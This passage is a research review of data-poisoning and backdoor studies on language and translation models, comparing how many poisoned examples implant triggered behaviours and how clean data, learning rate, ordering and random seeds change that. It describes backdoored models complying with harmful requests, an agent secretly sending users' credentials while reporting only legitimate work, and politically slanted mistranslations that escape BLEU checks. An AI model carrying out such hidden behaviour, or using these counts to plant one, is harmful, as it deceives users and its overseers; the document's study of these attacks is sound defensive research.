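The team also implanted the language-switching behavior from the pretraining experiments in GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The clean data were English questions with English answers. In each poisoned example, the trigger followed the question and the answer was in German. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. If success depended on the share of poisoned examples, the largest set would have needed thousands. Most settings had only two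 runs, and most of those at the largest size had one, so the exact counts are uncertain, but it is very unlikely that the largest set actually needed thousands.

Souly and colleagues also tried the harmful-question backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo. The amount of clean data again made little difference, although the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service fine-tunes models.

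Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar pattern with poisoned examples that contained no harmful answers. They added a one-word trigger to harmful questions and paired each question with the one-word answer "Sure". As in the Llama experiment, they included an equal number of harmful questions with refusals and filled the rest of the set with ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, including 5 to 250 poisoned ones. The curves for attack success nearly coincide across set sizes, and all level off at about 50 poisoned examples.

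Most of the clean data in these experiments had little to do with the implanted behavior. The ordinary instructions did not contain the trigger. The refusals did concern harmful questions, but their number rose with the number of poisoned examples. Both experiments therefore tested dilution by unrelated material. In a translation dataset where the trigger is a common phrase, adding honest data would also add correct translations of text containing the trigger, and neither experiment measured the effect of such examples.

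### From a few dozen examples to a thousand

Tan and colleagues measured two behaviors in the same models. The first was beginning the answer with "Sure" when the trigger was present. The rate of "Sure" answers rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50. The second was going on to give harmful content, which none of the poisoned examples contained. Once the "Sure" rate had leveled off, the Llama models gave harmful content on only 60% to 80% of the test questions, and the results varied more from run to run. Without the trigger, the 1B model gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of the questions.

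GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 and 2,500 examples, learned the word from about the same number of poisoned examples, but it produced almost no harmful content even with several hundred of them. Tan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safety training had separated agreeing to a request from answering it in this model, although they could not inspect it. A single poison count for the attack would mean little here, because the number needed depends on the behavior and the model.

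Models also needed more poisoned examples when the training data was less like the test questions. Tan and colleagues removed every harmful question from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples to reliably answer harmful questions with "Sure", roughly three times as many as before. The 1B Llama model continued with harmful content about 20% of the time, compared with 5% without the trigger.

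*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, rather than a word or phrase in the text. A language model has to track each word's position, so it also has information about the input's length. The researchers trained models to classify texts and to choose one particular category whenever the input reached a certain length. Their usual training set had 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. When they used only 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate still averaged 91.4%, with a spread of 8.5 percentage points.

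Part of that success is chance, because even a clean model put 25% of the test inputs into the attacker's category in the main test, which sorted news into topics. More importantly, the experiment varied the amount of poison but kept the clean data fixed. It therefore shows that 90 examples can suffice, but not whether the result depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Wen and colleagues write that even a small batch of seemingly harmless data is enough. Their experiment supports this for a set of about 3,000 examples but did not test larger sets.

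*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the highest count. The researchers fine-tuned agents to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in an agent's instructions fell in a chosen year, the agent was meant to issue the right command along with a second one that sent the user's credentials to an outsider, and then describe only the legitimate work. The researchers made each poisoned example by copying a clean conversation, changing the year and adding the extra command.

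To find how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the extra command appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests, and 63 of the runs met this standard. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Successful runs became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

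The share of poisoned examples did not reliably predict whether a run would implant the backdoor. It was implanted in 22 of the 48 runs with 25% to 35% poison, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35% to 45%. A high share did not make up for a low number of poisoned examples. The evidence about dilution is weaker, because the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest. Nobody has tested whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still implant this behavior among 100,000 clean ones.

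It is unclear why this behavior needed so many more examples. It may have been harder to learn because the agent had to produce an exact command, keep doing its normal job and say nothing about the addition. The trigger may also have been harder to learn than a rare word, which stands out more. Every clean conversation also had a date, but from a different year, so the model had to learn which year mattered. The result fits with Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, in which 250 documents failed to make an agent run an attacker's command. However, both studies' agent experiments used new triggers as well as new behaviors, and neither study measured the effects of the two separately.

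### Clean data and the trigger

Clean data had a different effect in the agent experiment, where it determined whether the model issued the hidden command only on triggered requests. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models with an installed backdoor issued the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 clean examples, the median backdoored model leaked credentials on 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone watching its commands would have noticed. With 3,181 clean examples, the median was 0.3%.

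Tan and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind in GPT-3.5-turbo. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, raising the training set from 1,000 to 2,500 examples cut the rate of harmful answers to questions without the trigger from about 15% to almost zero. A service that adds clean data may make a backdoor harder to notice without making it weaker. In most realistic cases the attacker would not have to add clean data, because the service's clean documents would far outnumber the poisoned ones.

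Clean examples that contain the trigger can weaken a backdoor. Wen and colleagues added correctly labeled texts that met the trigger's length condition. With 20 of these, the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time for all three versions of the trigger. With 100, the success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length and 87% when it was a range of lengths, but stayed at 95% when it was any length above a threshold. The test apparently used the usual 300 poisoned examples, so the clean examples with the trigger were still a minority. It doesn't show what happens when a trigger is so common that clean examples containing it outnumber the poisoned ones.

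Ordinary performance tests gave little warning of the implanted behaviors. Souly and colleagues closely examined one Llama model, which they had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful questions that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without any poison 50%, so the lowest score did not identify the poisoned model. The fine-tuned models scored lower than the original partly because they had trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

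### Learning rate, order and chance

Fine-tuning settings can change the number of poisoned examples needed as much as the data do. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at several learning rates. Reaching an 80% success rate took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect than any they found from increasing the clean data a hundredfold. A low learning rate therefore gives some protection, though the model also learns the clean examples more slowly.

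The team usually shuffled the poisoned and clean data together, which worked best for the attacker. When they put the poison at the beginning, the clean training that followed mostly removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the main result, by contrast, mixing the poison into a set of that size hardly weakened the attack. Its success seems to have depended on whether the model kept encountering poison until the end of training.

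Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. Many developers lower the learning rate steadily during fine-tuning, and under that schedule late poisoned examples had almost no effect because the updates to the model were too small by then. If a service trains on documents in the order it captures them, the capture date could determine whether an attack works.

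Twenty poisoned examples could implant a backdoor when they came before the clean examples, but not when they came after. It also took fewer poisoned examples to implant the backdoor after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000, so training on clean examples first seems to make a model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

Whether a model learns the behavior also depends partly on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed. The attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The training loss, the measure of error that developers normally watch during training, was nearly identical in all four, so the owner could not have used it to tell which models had learned the behavior. Because results can vary this much between seeds, Pallakonda and colleagues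 decline to state the probability of success at any particular count. If two of four runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

### What further training removed

Some evidence suggests that a backdoor can survive later fine-tuning on a different task. Wen and colleagues trained a model on programming examples so that it revealed its operator's confidential instructions when the input was long enough. They then fine-tuned it to classify news on unpoisoned data. It reached 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, but still revealed the instructions about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. The behavior they implanted with 90 examples was a different one, so this test does not show that a backdoor implanted with so few examples would survive.

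Training aimed at the implanted behavior reduces it much faster. Souly and colleagues poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these question-and-answer pairs brought the language-switching rate below 30%. As with the similar test on a pretrained model, this required knowing what the backdoor did. The news-sorting test is closer to what a service would do if it suspected nothing and was adapting an old model to a new job.

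### Model size

Souly and colleagues report that *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found larger models easier to poison, and they consider their own results consistent with that. Later fine-tuning studies do not settle the question. Tan and colleagues found about the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but their attack succeeded nearly every time on all of them, so the test can't show which model would have needed the least poison.

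In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the largest of three models was clearly the most vulnerable to one trigger. There is some evidence that larger models are easier to poison, and none in these studies that size protects them. All the open models in these studies have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the size of GPT-3.5-turbo is not public.

### The counts side by side

The table gives the lowest number of poisoned examples at which each attack worked, or the range in which it began to work. Where a study varied only this number, the training data column gives the single dataset size it used.

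| Study | Model | Behavior | Clean or total training data | Poison count needed | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan and colleagues | T5 | Labels negative text positive if it contains a chosen name | Not varied | As few as 100 | Share of negative texts labeled positive; no fixed cutoff |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000–100,000 | About 30–34, from the fitted equation | 80% of triggered requests |
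| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000–100,000 | 50–90 | More than 80% of triggered questions |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | Begins with a word of agreement | 1,000–10,000 | 20–50 | Nearly 100% of triggered questions |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | Gives harmful content after agreeing | 1,000–10,000 | About 50 | The rate stops rising, at 60–80% |
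| Wen and colleagues | Open models, mostly about 4B | Picks a chosen category for inputs of a certain length | 3,000 | 90 | 91% on average; no fixed cutoff |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Adds a hidden command | 795–3,181 | None below 750; common from about 1,000 | At least 90% of triggered requests |

The different definitions of success alone make a strict comparison impossible. A run with 88.6% success is a failure in the last row but would be a success in the third. Chance also produces some behaviors more often than others. A model that sorts news will often pick the attacker's category by accident, but accidentally sending out a password is very rare.

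The training procedures differed too. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues made one pass through the Llama data, Pallakonda and colleagues made two, and Wen and colleagues made three. Wen and colleagues' 90 poisoned examples therefore amounted to 270 exposures. Wan and colleagues found that repeated passes made their poison more effective, so counts from one pass and from three aren't directly comparable. Learning rates also varied, and in GPT-3.5-turbo changing the learning rate alone moved the count from 20 to 90. Training settings could easily account for differences of this size between rows.

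The gap between a few dozen examples and 750 is harder to explain that way. Pallakonda and colleagues used two passes and a higher learning rate than the Llama experiments, which should have reduced the number of examples needed, although they also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The behavior or its trigger probably accounts for much of the difference. Measuring how much would require implanting the German answers and the hidden command in the same model, with the same trigger and settings.

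## Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

A backdoor depends on what the model learns about the text that tends to follow a trigger, and most clean documents contain no evidence about that. This is the best-supported explanation of why adding clean documents does so little to weaken a backdoor. If a model learned only averages, such as how often its training text is in German, 250 poisoned documents would matter a hundred times less in a corpus a hundred times larger. Researchers have also suggested that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned examples, and that larger models learn from fewer examples, but the evidence for both ideas is weaker.

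### Clean examples that lack the trigger

Suppose a rare trigger word occurs in only 250 documents and is followed by gibberish every time. A good language model should predict gibberish after that word whether the corpus holds a million other documents or a billion, because none of the others contains the word. The extra documents make gibberish rarer overall, but its frequency after the trigger stays at 100%. Poisoning without a trigger should be easier to dilute, because every clean example of the task is then evidence against the implanted behavior.

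In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned examples with and without a trigger. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger. Afterwards, 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning that a second model judged them coherent but at odds with human values. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions to the training data cut the rate to between 3% and 6%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. In other runs, they added a trigger to the 1,500 poisoned examples, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. With the same amount of clean data, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, compared with 3% to 5% when it was absent.

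That trigger described the assistant as malicious, so it may have encouraged the behavior by itself. But a meaningless tag also triggered it. With 6,000 poisoned examples and 30,000 clean ones, the misalignment rate was 39% to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. Each setting had only two to four runs, but the differences are large.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with input length as the trigger also fits this explanation, because clean examples weakened the backdoor once they were long enough to meet the trigger condition themselves. Experiments on translation models test this overlap between clean examples and triggers more directly.

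Unrelated clean data does little to weaken a backdoor because the trigger is rare. This rarity doesn't explain why a model needs 250 poisoned documents rather than five, or why a hidden command took at least 750.

### Updates on poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must be updated a certain number of times on batches containing poison. If so, a minimum count would make sense. When poison is spread thinly through a large corpus, almost every poisoned document falls into a batch with no other poisoned documents, so 250 documents produce about 250 such updates however much clean text lies between them.

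Their experiments with Pythia give this some support. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. When each poisoned batch held the same amount of poison, the model needed about the same number of poisoned passages to learn the behavior at all three spacings. Up to four clean batches in a row therefore did little to undo what it had learned.

The hypothesis also fits the finding that denser batches needed more poisoned passages, because 1,000 passages are spread over about ten Pythia batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. However, the denser arrangement needed slightly fewer updates, so the amount of poison in each batch had some effect too.

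### Larger models and fewer examples

Some fine-tuning results suggest that larger models learn more from each poisoned example, which could offset the dilution in their larger training sets. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. Larger models also reached a given error rate with less training.

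Other results are less consistent. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), a version of the study by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, found that larger models picked up poisoned behavior faster on average, but that Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, notes that Wan and colleagues found larger models more resistant to one kind of attack, meant to implant a backdoor that would work across all tasks. The review calls the evidence limited and somewhat conflicting.

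Model size also cannot explain why Souly and colleagues needed almost no additional poison when they fine-tuned a single Llama model on a hundred times more data. Larger size may offset some of the effect of dilution in pretraining, but dilution had very little effect in that experiment.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke and colleagues also found that some backdoors barely formed until the researchers added clean data. They named the effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

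Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue wordless lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

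The extra updates that came with the larger dataset do not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German at most 4% of the time. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A second set of runs at 30% gave 36.7%, so the peak rate is uncertain.

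A similar effect appeared without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael to name a bird species, each answered with an outdated name from a 19th-century book. When they asked general questions in Michael's name, 8.1% of the answers read as if they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The scoring model was lenient. In a hand check of 220 answers from related runs that it had counted as 19th-century, the main rater agreed with only 55.5%. The true rates are therefore probably lower, though leniency alone would not produce such a large increase.

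The researchers also saw the effect in a small image classifier, which they trained for the same number of updates in every run. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The classifier then read 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

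The clean data had to resemble the poison. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero, while replacing half of them only weakened the effect. Clarke and colleagues warn that testing a set of documents in isolation can miss a backdoor that forms only when they are mixed with clean documents of the same kind.

They showed this only in fine-tuning, using two small language models and the image classifier. They note that in earlier poisoning studies, reducing the amount of clean data had never weakened the implanted behavior. Homeopathic learning is therefore probably a special case, and the gibberish and harmful-request backdoors do not necessarily depend on it.

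### Too little poison

Even 100,000 clean lists could not make up for too few poisoned ones. With 400 poisoned lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. By the end of training, it answered in German 18% of the time with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, needed a few thousand poisoned lists in a dataset of 30,000.

Near the minimum, the results do not fit the simplest version of the update-step hypothesis, in which only the number of updates that include poisoned examples matters. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists with several batch sizes. Over ten passes through the data, smaller batches would spread the poisoned lists over more updates, about 4,800 with batches of 16 compared with about 2,800 with batches of 256. The smaller batches should therefore have worked at least as well, but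 all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 failed completely, while the three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%, 2% and 24%.

Extra clean data also weakened the implanted behavior when the number of poisoned lists was near the minimum needed. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues link the decline to batches averaging fewer than one poisoned list. An average of one per batch cannot be a strict requirement, because with 1,500 poisoned lists the peak rate was still at least 42% when batches averaged only 0.48. Clean updates may partly undo the poisoned ones, with a visible effect only when there are barely enough poisoned lists.

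The optimizer, the rule that converts errors into parameter changes, may also matter. The successful runs used AdamW, which scales each parameter's change according to the size of its recent adjustments. A parameter that only rare examples affect can therefore still change a lot, which might help a model learn a rare trigger. With plain gradient descent, which has no such scaling, Gemma-3-4b-it never learned to answer in German. Clarke and colleagues caution that those runs may have had too little training.

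### A regression with two weights

Clarke and colleagues explain homeopathic learning as a problem of attribution. Every poisoned list pairs a task (continuing a number series) with a trigger (the name Michael). Those lists alone give no basis for attributing the tendency toward German to one rather than the other. Clean lists contain the same task without that tendency, so the name is the likelier cause.

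Measurements inside two of the fine-tuned models are consistent with this. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which an explicit instruction to speak German shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The instruction shifted them by 736 units. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, the activations shifted slightly in this direction on every prompt, by 100 units with the name Michael and 51 with other names. In the model trained on the mixture, they shifted by 600 units with Michael and hardly at all with other names.

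The researchers express the idea as a ridge regression, a method that fits weights to data while penalizing large ones. The following simplified version is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a language model. Let a be the weight on the task and b the weight on the trigger, and choose both to minimize

n_p(1 − a − b)² + n_c·a² + λ(a² + b²)

There are n_p poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger and have a target value of 1 for the implanted behavior. The n_c clean examples contain only the task and have a target of 0. The penalty λ holds both weights near zero, just as a fine-tuned model tends to stay near its starting point. The larger b is, the stronger the backdoor. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

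b = 1 / (1 + λ/n_p + λ/(λ + n_c))

The fraction λ/n_p shrinks only as the number of poisoned examples grows. Adding clean examples shrinks the other fraction, λ/(λ + n_c), which reflects the confusion between task and trigger. With 250 poisoned examples, no clean ones and λ = 100, the task weight and the trigger weight b are both 0.42. With 10,000 clean examples, the task weight falls to 0.007 and b rises to 0.71. A million clean examples also give a b of 0.71, because almost no confusion was left to remove. With only 25 poisoned examples, b is 0.20 even with a million clean ones.

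This small model reproduces the benefit from clean data, the limit to that benefit and the need for enough poison. In the version by Clarke and colleagues, the task is a stronger feature than the trigger, so the trigger gets almost no weight without clean data. Clean examples in that version can also resemble the poison to varying degrees, which explains why general instructions fail.

They list several results that their model does not explain. It predicts that poison alone will never work, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean ones. It also leaves out batches, so it cannot explain the harm that extra clean data did near the minimum.

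### When the share matters again

The result changes if the penalty grows with the dataset. Suppose λ is 0.01 times the total number of examples, as happens when one minimizes the average error per example instead of the total error and keeps the penalty added to that average fixed.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Trigger weight b, λ = 100 | Trigger weight b, λ = 0.01 × total examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
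| 250 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 250 | 100,000 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

With the growing penalty, an attacker would need about 25,000 poisoned examples among a million clean ones to bring b back to 0.70, the same share as 250 among 10,000. Both versions of the regression use the same data, so whether the number or the share matters depends on the training procedure.

Language-model training has no single setting that corresponds to λ, but some training choices are comparable. In the fine-tuning experiments, the models were trained on the whole dataset, including every poisoned example, however many clean ones there were. A service could instead draw examples at random from a growing archive and stop after a fixed number of updates. If the archive became ten times larger without any new poison, the model would be trained on about a tenth as many poisoned examples.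 The share would then matter because it would determine that number.

Mathematical work on backdoors also gives varying results. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews earlier proofs. Some guarantee a backdoor from a constant number of poisoned examples, though that number can be very large. Others give weak guarantees when poisoned examples are a small share of the dataset.

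Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, started from the near-constant count and calculated how strong a trigger must be when the poison share is small. They studied a classifier with a single artificial neuron and measured a trigger's strength by how far it moves an input. In a linear version of the classifier, the effect of the attack depends on the poison share multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength, so cutting the share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times stronger for the same effect. If the neuron can also learn a squared feature that responds to the trigger, the effect depends on the share multiplied by the fourth power of the strength, and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times stronger.

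In their experiments with image classifiers, networks that could learn new features also needed weaker triggers than networks that could not. The share still matters in this theory, but less than one might expect. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it gives no absolute number of poisoned examples to compare with 250. It is also not obvious how to define the strength of a trigger phrase in text.

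The share plays a larger part in damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text in which they had corrupted a chosen share of the tokens. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^k

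where ε is the poison share and C and k are numbers fitted to the results. Both numbers changed with model size and the length of training.

The fitted k was not a whole number, which surprised the researchers because they could prove that a broad class of smooth models generally gives k = 2. They propose that rare examples carrying a lot of information explain the difference. A training process that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of this information, and this tradeoff can produce a fractional exponent. In their solvable regression model, with one moderately heavy-tailed distribution of examples, k is 0.6 when the number of parameters grows with the data and 1.33 when data are plentiful. Doubling the poison share would then increase the damage by about 50% in the first case and 150% in the second.

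Halder and colleagues did not measure whether a backdoor worked, and they used larger poison shares than the backdoor studies did. Perplexity on clean text depends on everything the model has learned, whereas a backdoor test uses only inputs that contain the trigger. As a service adds clean text, a poisoned model's general quality should therefore get closer to a clean model's, even if the backdoor stays just as strong.

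## Experiments on translation models

The most direct research on collisions, where one training set holds both honest and poisoned examples of the same phrase, comes from translation. The main experiments date from 2021, four years before the 250-document study, and used models built only for translation. A few dozen poisoned translation pairs could corrupt a phrase that had no honest examples, even among some 200,000 clean pairs, but corrupting a phrase with several thousand honest examples took thousands of poisoned pairs. In every experiment, the attacker chose the words in the target text, which the model learns to produce.

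### One German phrase

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, tried to make German-to-English systems mistranslate one chosen phrase without affecting other translations. In their main example, German sentences about helping refugees became English sentences about stopping them. The same system still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly when they appeared separately. A second attack turned "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants". In both cases the phrase itself is the trigger, so the input needs no unusual word, and anyone who writes about the subject sets off the backdoor.

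In this design, the attacker writes both sides of each poisoned pair. The German is an ordinary sentence, and the English translates it accurately except at the chosen phrase.

Such pairs could reach a real system because developers gather translations from the web. To test whether collection software would accept them, Xu and colleagues put 144 poisoned pairs into downloaded copies of bilingual news pages from the UN Refugee Agency. They ran Bitextor, the software behind one of the largest public collections of translated text, with a strict quality filter. It extracted 35% of the poisoned pairs and 42% of similar pairs with correct translations. The filter checks whether two sentences are translations of each other, and a pair with one wrong word still mostly passes.

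For the first training experiments, the team used about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks. They removed the 33 pairs that contained a correct translation of "immigrants" (there were none for "help refugees"). They then added from two to several thousand poisoned pairs and trained a model from scratch. They tested it on separate sentences, 5,000 for "immigrants" and 256 for "help refugees", and counted a success only when the exact mistranslation appeared.

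With 16 poisoned pairs, or 0.008% of the data, the attack on "help refugees" succeeded more than 60% of the time. For "immigrants", the success rate rose fastest between 16 and 32 pairs. Both rates leveled off at higher counts, so using thousands of pairs gave the attacker little advantage over using a few hundred.

Sixteen pairs is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues later needed in pretraining, but the numbers are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the data, so the model processed 480 poisoned pairs, counting repeats. A translation pair also directly specifies the output for a given input, whereas a pretraining document is only text to predict.

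With 32 poisoned pairs each, the attack also generally worked on ten names, including Google, Stanford University, Shakespeare and Albert Einstein. The researchers then tried adding ten adjectives to "immigrants". Flattering and hostile adjectives worked about equally well. Those that were rare in the clean data tended to do better (a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success), though ten adjectives are too few to be sure of the pattern. A likely reason is that a model that has seen "cheap" in many clean pairs has learned to write it only when the German contains a word for it.

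### Ordinary translations stayed the same

The owner of a poisoned system would not have detected the poisoning from BLEU, the usual quality score. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On a general test set, it stayed about the same however much poison the team added.

On sentences that mentioned immigrants or contained the word "illegal", BLEU rose as the amount of poison increased. Apart from the one wrong phrase, the poisoned pairs were good translations on the right subject, so they probably helped the model with similar sentences. An owner who judged each source of training data by how much it improved the system might therefore collect more from the poisoned source.

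Xu and colleagues compared three model designs. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, translated best, with a BLEU score of 29.6, and was the easiest to poison. An older design scored 25.2 and was the hardest to poison. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the transformer was the smallest of the three, with 61 million parameters, while the others had 129 million and 187 million. Models that are better at learning correct translations also seem to learn wrong ones more easily.

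### Collisions

In the first training experiments, the data contained no unpoisoned translations of the targeted phrase. Xu and colleagues compare this to a new topic, such as COVID-19, or a newly known politician. When the phrase is common, some pairs translate the German as "help refugees" and others as "stop refugees", a conflict the researchers named a "collision".

The researchers measured the effect of honest pairs containing the phrase by adding 16, 128 or 1,024 of them and leaving the rest of the corpus alone. For "immigrants", 16 honest pairs doubled the number of poisoned pairs needed for a success rate of about 80%. The success rate fell toward zero when honest pairs greatly outnumbered poisoned ones, and approached 100% when the reverse was true.

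With equal numbers of honest and poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded more often with 128 of each than with 16, and more often still with 1,024. Xu and colleagues conclude that the absolute numbers matter more than the ratio. Part of the effect may come from their scoring, which counted any output other than the exact mistranslation as a failed attack. A model that has seen a phrase only a few times may produce neither translation.

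### A system trained on 30 million pairs

Xu and colleagues then rebuilt the German-to-English system that had won the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They trained it from scratch on 29.6 million pairs, of which 6,356 contained correct translations of "immigrants". The competition data originally had 9,868 such pairs, but the team removed those that also appeared in the material they used to build and test the attack.

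| Poisoned pairs | Share of all training pairs | Share of pairs containing the phrase | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 0.002% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 14% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 24% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% |

BLEU stayed between 40.4 and 40.8 in all these runs, compared with 40.7 for the same system without poison.

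The poisoned pairs had a disproportionate effect. At 4,096, they were still a minority of the pairs containing the phrase, yet the mistranslation appeared in 87% of the tests. One possible reason is that the team drew the test and poisoned sentences from the same pool, so they may have resembled each other more than they resembled the remaining honest pairs. An attacker who cannot predict what kind of text the system will translate might do worse.

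The number of honest examples of the phrase protected it, while the size of the whole corpus seems to have mattered little. In the small corpus with 1,024 honest examples of "help refugees", the success rate rose most steeply between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs. In the large corpus, which was 150 times bigger and had about six times as many honest examples of its targeted phrase, the steep rise came between 1,024 and 4,096. If the poisoned share of the whole corpus had determined the success rate, the steep rise should have come between 77,000 and 154,000 poisoned pairs.

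This comparison is indirect because the phrase and the model changed along with the corpus. Xu and colleagues never varied corpus size while holding the number of clean examples of the phrase constant. Still, the result agrees with the later fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which a hundredfold increase in unrelated clean data made almost no difference. Collecting more text protects common phrases because it usually brings more clean examples of them, but it does little to protect the name of a village or person that the new text never mentions.

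### Poison before and during fine-tuning

Attacking the same system through fine-tuning took far fewer poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues downloaded the released version of the 2019 winner, whose training data had included thousands of unpoisoned translations of "immigrants", and fine-tuned it on the corpus of talks. With 32 poisoned pairs among the roughly 197,000, the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, so the earlier unpoisoned examples offered very little protection. When they trained the system from scratch, they used 128 times as many poisoned pairs (4,096), and the attack succeeded 87% of the time.

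A controlled comparison gave the same result. One set of runs used up to 8,192 honest pairs in the first training stage and the poisoned pairs in the second. The other set combined the same honest and poisoned pairs in a single stage. The attack worked better when the honest pairs came first, apparently because the model lost much of what it had learned from them when it was later fine-tuned.

The effect of poisoned pairs in the first stage faded in the same way. The team trained models on the talks with 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs, then fine-tuned them on 361,400 pairs of news commentary that contained only unpoisoned translations of "immigrants". The attack's average success rate afterwards was at most 3%, and almost zero in most settings.

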